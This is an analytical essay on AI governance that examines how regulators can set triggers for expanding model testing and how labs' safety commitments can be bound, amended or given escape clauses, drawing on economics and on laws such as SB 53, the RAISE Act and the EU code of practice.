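The regulator now has a signpost, its workload ratio, and a limit of 1. It still needs a trigger, and that depends on how long its response takes. Suppose it plans to hire a second team, which takes nine months. It also needs three months to collect and check each set of figures and one month to decide, so the whole response takes 13. If the ratio is growing exponentially, the trigger is:

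trigger = limit × 2^(−response time ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of 18 months, the ratio reaches 1 in month 18. The response has to begin by month 5, when the ratio is 2^(−13/18), or about 0.61. A regulator that waited until the ratio reached 0.9 would get its second team about ten months late.

Standby contracts shorten the response. If outside testers can start within three months, the total falls to seven.

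| | Ratio doubles every 18 months | Ratio doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption fails | Month 18 | Month 9 |
| Last safe start, hiring a team (13 months) | Month 5, at a ratio of 0.61 | Four months ago |
| Last safe start, standby contracts (7 months) | Month 11, at 0.76 | Month 2, at 0.58 |

If the faster trend holds, the regulator would be too late even if it began hiring on the day it adopted its plan. The plan's first year therefore includes signing the contracts now, even if the regulator never uses them.

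The regulator won't know which column applies, but it can choose the lower trigger, 0.58, which is safe in both. If the slower trend turns out to be right, the ratio will reach 0.58 in month 4 and the regulator will call in the testers seven months earlier than necessary, at a cost of seven months of fees.

The trigger has to use recent figures. If the regulator averages a year of releases to smooth out random gaps, the average reflects conditions about six months earlier, so a seven-month response takes 13 months. Asking labs for their planned release dates would avoid much of this delay.

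Adding testers also has a sell-by date. Doubling the team's capacity raises the limit from 1 to 2, which lasts for one more doubling, or only nine months under the faster trend. A five-year plan would need six or seven doublings of capacity. The regulator's map therefore needs a different kind of action later on, such as embedded evaluators, whose work doesn't have to fit between releases. Arranging their access takes time too, so it needs its own trigger.

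The example is plausible. If each test takes 60 days, Anthropic's Mythos series alone, at one model every 72 days, would put a single team's ratio at 0.83.

### Plans to prepare before a crisis

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applies similar thinking to relations between countries in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*. He expects AI to let people design and build complex systems, from factories to weapons, very quickly. Nobody in an AI arms race can predict how fast AI will advance, what rivals will build or how a war with AI on both sides would end. Drexler concludes that racing to win risks humanity's survival for little potential reward.

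He doesn't ask governments to stop racing now, which he considers unrealistic. He expects mounting risks to break the present consensus at some point, and he wants detailed alternatives to be ready when that happens. He thinks AI will by then be able to help build defensive systems and ways of verifying agreements quickly, so the shortage will be of well-developed plans. He proposes technical and institutional studies of how such systems could work, analysis of how countries' views of their own interests might change, and discussions with influential thinkers in rival countries.

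Drexler also sketches how this could unfold. Studies and unofficial talks come first. Growing uncertainty then forces governments to reconsider, and they use the existing plans as the basis for negotiation. Countries then deploy defences that others can verify, until the arrangement becomes stable.

The 2020 lockdown is a good argument for his approach, because British ministers had to improvise a measure nobody had studied in advance. Preparation is also cheap compared with an arms race, and it can start before people agree on how dangerous AI is. The incident hotline the White House has agreed with China is a small step in this kind of preparation.

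Drexler's plan is weakest on timing. He wants the change to come late in the race but before a crisis, and he gives no signpost by which a government could recognize that moment. The plan also depends on AI being able to build trustworthy verification quickly. He notes that changes in military forces might take years, though AI could compress them into months. A government that relied on months when the work takes years would be in the same position as the Environment Agency with its barrier. Under assumption-based planning, a government would treat that speed as a key assumption and look for an early test of it, such as whether inspectors from two rival countries can verify a limit on a single computing cluster, and how long they take.

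Rivalry can also rule out cooperation before anyone needs it. Drexler touches on this when he warns that actions that would damage relations do more harm if conflict isn't inevitable. Keeping channels open with a rival preserves the option to cooperate, just as securing land for a barrier preserves the option to build it.

### When a trigger measures the wrong thing

One argument for leaving such turning points vague is that AI changes quickly, so a trigger written today may measure the wrong thing by the time it matters. California's computing threshold already misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and OpenAI gave up on two coding tests in five months. Even on the Thames, where conditions change far more slowly, the closure count rose one winter because of something other than what it was meant to measure.

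A trigger lasts longer if it measures the planning assumption itself. The regulator's ratio does this, so it would keep working if labs found an entirely new way to train models. A benchmark score or a quantity of computing power is a proxy for a danger and can stop tracking it. The ratio can still fail if someone games it. Dewar and colleagues warn that signposts must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. A lab could call a new model an update to avoid a test, so the regulator should define "new" by how a model performs on the regulator's own checks.

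Acting when either of two signposts triggers reduces the chance of missing a failure. If each has a 30% chance of missing it, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. This also produces more false alarms. If each gives one 10% of the time, at least one of them will do so 19% of the time. Planners can therefore use early, unreliable triggers for inexpensive actions, such as a reassessment or a standby contract, and require stronger evidence for actions that are expensive and hard to reverse.

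A broken signpost is most dangerous when it fails to trigger a reassessment, because nobody has a reason to check it. The regulator can guard against this by setting a date when the reassessment starts unless someone has confirmed that the signpost still measures what it should. The Environment Agency similarly reviews its indicators and methods along with the river, which led it to replace its old way of predicting closures. For AI, these dates would have to come much more often than every five years, given that models outgrew METR's software tests in little more than a year.

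A precise trigger is also easier to correct than a vague one. Because California's threshold is a number, anyone could see from Kaplan's disclosure that it was out of date. If the law had covered "very advanced" models without defining the term, companies and officials could have argued for years about whether anything had changed.

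## When should a safety commitment bind, and who should be able to change it?

A trigger can start a reassessment on time, but somebody still has to decide whether to keep the commitment. A lab that decides alone will often do so just when it would gain most from breaking its promise. If nobody can change the promise, the lab may be stuck with a mistake. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for central banks, government budgets and retirement savings, and much of what they found also applies to safety commitments.

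### Why a wise promise becomes tempting to break

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that choosing the best action at every moment can lead to a worse result than following a rule, even if everyone agrees on the goal and officials know exactly what each action will do. Before then, as Fischer (1988) recounts, there was an easy argument against binding a central bank to a rule. A bank that was free to choose could adopt any good policy the rule would produce, so freedom seemed at least as good.

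One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would rather have no houses there, but once people have built some, dams and levees are worth their cost. Builders expect this, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented the houses and made the dams unnecessary. A promise never to build dams wouldn't keep people away, because everyone knows the government would break it once people lived there.

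Their main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment depends on whether inflation surprises people:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

The natural rate is the unemployment rate when people predict inflation correctly, and λ is a positive number. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the natural rate is 5%. If people expect 2% inflation and the central bank allows 6%, unemployment falls to 3%. But people learn to expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%. If the bank had been unable to give in to the temptation, unemployment would have ended up the same and inflation would have been lower.

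The key assumption is that people act now on what they expect the policymaker to do later, even if they can't predict it perfectly. If the managers responsible for a lab's safeguards expect the company to release its next model on schedule whatever happens, they have less reason to hurry. The safeguards are then unfinished on the release date, and releasing anyway may be the best choice in that situation. Kydland and Prescott argue that such results can occur even when the policymaker considers the whole future. The official who builds the dams has no reason to consider how people's confidence in getting dams led them to build houses in the first place.

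A promise is therefore most worth binding when other people act on it. An internal goal that nobody relies on can change freely. The argument also allows exceptions, since Kydland and Prescott note that a plan can make each decision depend on events that people can observe. An if-then commitment is thus a proper rule, but problems arise when the lab decides afterwards which exceptions it had in mind.

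### When new information arrives

Kydland and Prescott's policymaker has nothing to learn. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies someone who expects both to learn something and to be tempted, such as a person saving for retirement who will want to overspend but may also have a good reason to spend more, like an illness. It would be best for this person to give up all choice in advance if temptation were the only problem, and to keep every choice open if new information were the only issue.

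When a person is tempted to overspend but also has needs that vary, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Under a condition on how those needs vary, the minimum is the only rule required, and the person can save more but never less. The person should have less freedom as temptation grows relative to the differences between genuine needs. For a lab, the temptation is the money and prestige from an early release, and the value of freedom depends on how wrong the safety rule might turn out to be. A capability jump can increase both the temptation and the value of freedom.

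Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two results from the original paper. They showed that the best arrangement may include "money-burning", in which a person gives up some resources for nothing, and that the person who reports the greatest need can be the one who does so. This sacrifice discourages people from exaggerating. A lab could apply this by agreeing in advance to give away the first month's revenue from any model it releases under an exception. It would then ask for an exception only if it had a strong reason.

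The trade-off between commitment and flexibility depends on the new information being private. If an outsider could see and verify it, the parties could write it into the agreement. A lab's knowledge of its own unreleased models is private in this sense, which is one reason embedded evaluators matter.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies the case where an overseer can check a decision-maker's private information at a cost. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The decision-maker chooses freely up to the limit and can exceed it by requesting an audit that confirms the need. Auditing every decision is never worthwhile, however cheap audits are. If audits are expensive, the overseer may do better by checking only medium-sized requests, but that requires sticking to some decisions that look wasteful when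 the time comes. An overseer who would give in should use a limit with an escape clause whenever auditing is worth doing at all.

Halac and Yared mostly assume that an audit reveals the truth perfectly. No audit can do that yet for a frontier model, so a lab also needs to know how good its reviewers must be.

### What an escape clause is worth

The following model is illustrative. A lab adopts a safety rule that has a 30% chance of proving mistaken, in which case keeping it costs 40 in some common unit of harm. If the rule is right, a lab that is free to choose still wrongly drops it half the time, which also costs 40. If the rule is mistaken, the free lab always drops it. The average costs are:

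strict binding: 0.3 × 40 = 12

free discretion: 0.7 × 0.5 × 40 = 14

Now add an escape clause with outside reviewers who stop 80% of wrongful departures and allow 70% of justified ones. Some wrongful departures still get through, and the reviewers refuse some justified ones:

escape clause: (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 40) + (0.3 × 0.3 × 40) = 2.8 + 3.6 = 6.4

The result changes if a mistaken rule is cheap to keep.

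| | Keeping a mistaken rule costs 40 | Keeping a mistaken rule costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict binding | 12 | 3 |
| Free discretion | 14 | 14 |
| Escape clause | 6.4 | 3.7 |

If M is the loss from keeping a mistaken rule, strict binding and the escape clause are equally good when 0.3M = 2.8 + 0.09M, which gives M ≈ 13. Below that, strict binding is better because the reviewers' mistakes do more harm than their flexibility prevents. M is probably in this range for a promise to publish test results or keep records of AI development, because a lab that does so unnecessarily loses little. For a promise to pause development, M is far above 13.

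The model leaves out the cost of reviews. The lab asks for an exception 65% of the time (35% wrongly and 30% rightly), so an escape clause that saves 5.6 is worthwhile if each review costs less than about 8.6. The model also leaves out Kydland and Prescott's effect. If strict binding makes managers finish safeguards sooner, and the clause reduces that benefit by more than 5.6, strict binding is better.

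Reviewers can be captured, meaning they depend on the lab for money, access or friendship and approve nearly everything. If they stop only 10% of wrongful departures and allow every justified one, the average cost rises to 12.6, slightly higher than with no exceptions. If they stop none, it is 14, the same as under free discretion.

Slow reviewers do less damage, provided the rule stays in force while they decide. If the costs build up evenly over a year and a review takes three months, the lab has a quarter of a year of strict binding and three quarters under the clause:

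0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 6.4 = 7.8

A review that took the whole year would result in a loss of 12, the same as strict binding. A three-month review would result in a loss of 8.3 if the lab could depart from the rule while it waited.

If a capability jump raises the chance that the rule is mistaken to 50%, the expected loss is 20 under strict binding but only 10 under free discretion, which helps explain why dropping a promise can look reasonable after a surprise. The escape clause still has the lowest expected loss, at 8. If the jump also makes releases more profitable, so that a lab with free discretion wrongly drops a good rule 90% of the time, the expected loss rises to 18 under discretion and 9.6 under the clause.

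### Goals, means and the direction of change

Holden Karnofsky argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. That is a sensible test for the details of an amendment rule.

A commitment can last longer if it fixes a goal and leaves open how to reach it. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation is more than one percentage point off target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and saying what the Bank will do. This works partly because the national statistics office measures inflation, so the Bank can't meet its target by changing how inflation is measured.

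The EU uses a similar approach for the most advanced AI models. Developers can show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code's safety chapter requires them to keep certain large-scale risks "acceptable", and the chapter's preamble recognizes alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Each developer defines what is acceptable, though it must justify its criteria, so this goal is less fixed than an inflation target.

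Numerical thresholds are usually part of how a commitment achieves its purpose. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a warning from the chairs who led the drafting that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. California's threshold has the opposite problem, since Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less computation than the law specifies. Legislators in both places wanted to cover the most advanced models, and they can replace the numbers without changing that goal.

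Tightening a commitment should be easier than loosening it, as with the minimum-saving rule. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how world trade agreements already do this. A government can set any tariff it likes below an agreed cap, but must have its circumstances verified before going above it. Likewise, a lab could add a safeguard in an afternoon, but would have to give notice and reasons and get outside approval before removing one.

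It isn't always obvious whether a lab is tightening or loosening a commitment. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its threshold for new biological weapons loosened it by raising the ability a model needed, but tightened it by lowering the harm the model had to be able to cause. One workable test is to count a change as tightening only if the old text already allowed everything the new text allows. Mixed changes would count as loosening.

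Making safety commitments hard to loosen also makes labs reluctant to tighten them, because they may never be able to undo the change. Labs can avoid this by adopting a new safeguard as a trial, with an end date and a stated condition for keeping it.

### Notice and published reasons

A notice period gives other people time to object before a change takes effect. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country that wants to leave must give three months' notice and describe the extraordinary events that led to its decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended it that June after talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the old notice and would be out the next day. The notice period had allowed time for diplomacy in 1993, but the three months should have started over in 2003.

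California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require advance notice (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A lab could therefore loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessment no later than the release, which might alert careful readers. The law doesn't define "material".

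New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form on 27 March 2026, copies this duty almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least every 12 months after a model's release, sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
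| After a change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Same | Record how and why in a changelog, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days |
| Outside approval of changes | None | None | None, but the framework must describe any influence outsiders have on whether a model goes ahead |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None under the code, but breaching the AI Act can cost 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

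The EU version gives regulators better information because they see the whole text, but the public may see only a summary. The code also requires a developer to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. If the developer then sends a copy within five business days, the AI Office should have about a week to read it before release. That is enough time to ask questions but not for a serious review. The code sets no similar waiting period for later updates.

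A longer notice period could have mattered in February 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after it replaced its scaling policy, so more than six weeks' notice would have kept the old policy in force when the first customers got access. Anthropic had time to give that notice, since it had discussed the rewrite internally for about a year. But California's rule would have been easy to satisfy, because Anthropic published its reasons on the day of the change.

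Both state laws also prohibit large developers from violating their own frameworks. A voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once it's in the framework, at least until the developer changes it, so labs have an incentive to include less. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and on 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its own Frontier Governance Framework, explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The legally binding document may therefore not be the company's best-known policy. However, California defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so its attorney general could argue that the better-known policies count too.

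### Who should approve an exception

Someone other than the lab needs to decide whether an escape clause's conditions are met. Under METR's 2023 proposal for scaling policies, which Karnofsky quotes, a lab could continue if rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and the lab had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. That admission would have been embarrassing, but the lab itself would still have judged whether the conditions were met.

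GovAI's analysts point out that if Anthropic had kept its commitment to pause but relied on an exception for small additional risks, it would have had an incentive to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't.

Germany's limit on government borrowing has a stronger escape clause. Until 2010, the government could exceed the limit because of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could describe many recessions. Since then, the clause has covered natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and seriously affect its finances. Parliament must approve both the exception and a plan for paying back the extra debt, according to Halac and Yared. The repayment plan is worth copying. A lab that releases a model without a required safeguard could have to publish a date for adding it.

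Germany's parliament is not a very independent reviewer of exceptions to the country's borrowing limit, because the government usually has a majority there. In 2021 the governing parties moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. Germany's constitutional court struck the transfer down in November 2023, partly because the government hadn't shown how the spending related to the emergency. Similarly, a lab's board can approve exceptions to a safety commitment, but someone who doesn't answer to the board should be able to overturn them.

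Government offices are the obvious reviewers, since they don't depend on a lab for funding or access. But they may be slow, and they have their own interests, such as beating a rival country. Independent evaluators know the AI models better but need the lab's cooperation. A lab could reduce both problems by requiring approval from one of each for anything that loosens a safeguard, though this would also block more justified exceptions. In the model, if each reviewer allows 70% of justified exceptions and they judge independently, both will allow only 49%.

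Reviewers also need a deadline, with the old rule staying in force if they miss it.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date prompts people to review a commitment, but it matters whether the commitment ends or continues if they don't. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Congress didn't renew the ban, so it ended in September 2004 without a vote to repeal it. If a lab's promise to test its models expired the same way, the lab could drop it by not meeting to renew it.

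Expiry is safer when it inconveniences the organization that wants more freedom. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts, and to renew it every two years or whenever the information materially changes. Without a current statement, the developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty is weak for a company with revenue of more than $500 million, at $1,000 a day (about $365,000 a year) plus any unpaid fees. But the law is right to let the developer's permission lapse while its duties continue.

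The numbers and tests in a safety framework should expire, but its goal should stay in force. If a test expires without being renewed, the lab would have to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

Two years is too long between reviews of a developer's safety framework, though it may suit the EU code itself. The code's chairs suggested updating it about every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases, so that companies could plan. Under the code, a developer must reassess its framework every year, and sooner if it has reason to think that a model's abilities have changed materially or are likely to. After a capability jump, that condition would trigger a review long before the yearly one.

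### Whether any voluntary promise can bind under competition

Sceptics can object that amendment rules are irrelevant, because a lab that is falling behind will drop any voluntary promise that slows it down. Even before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, GovAI's analysts thought a pause was unlikely.

The objection is largely right for expensive promises. A purely self-interested lab keeps a promise only if it expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Suppose releasing a model six weeks early brings in $60 million, and the chance of anyone discovering the broken promise is 50%. The lab would keep its promise only if it expected getting caught to cost more than $120 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it. Under the AI Act, a lab with $20 billion in yearly sales could face a fine of up to $600 million, which might. So an expensive promise binds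 a lab only to the extent that outsiders can make breaking it expensive.

Competition is a poor excuse for breaking promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing a changelog or giving a month's notice before weakening a safeguard, because keeping them won't make a lab lose the race.

Competition also makes free discretion worse. In the model, if pressure from rivals raises the chance that a lab wrongly drops a good rule from 50% to 90%, the loss is 25.2 under discretion, still 12 under strict binding, and 8.6 under the escape clause. If a lab says competition keeps it from binding itself, that is a reason for someone else to hold the decision.

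A promise can change behaviour even if it can be broken. Karnofsky says the original scaling policies were meant to work through embarrassment, because a company would try hard not to miss a standard it had publicly linked to safety. But this depends on people expecting the company to care, and each promise it withdraws gives them less reason to expect that.

The state laws address part of the objection because they also cover rivals. Every developer with a model above the computing threshold and more than $500 million in revenue must follow its own framework and explain any changes. But neither law sets a minimum for the safeguards themselves, so labs can still compete by promising less. Amador and colleagues' result suggests adding a legal minimum that labs are free to exceed.

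SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Davis Polk notes that President Trump issued an order in December 2025 that could lead to lawsuits against states over their AI laws. If federal law overrode the state rules without replacing them, American labs could again change their safety frameworks without having to explain why.
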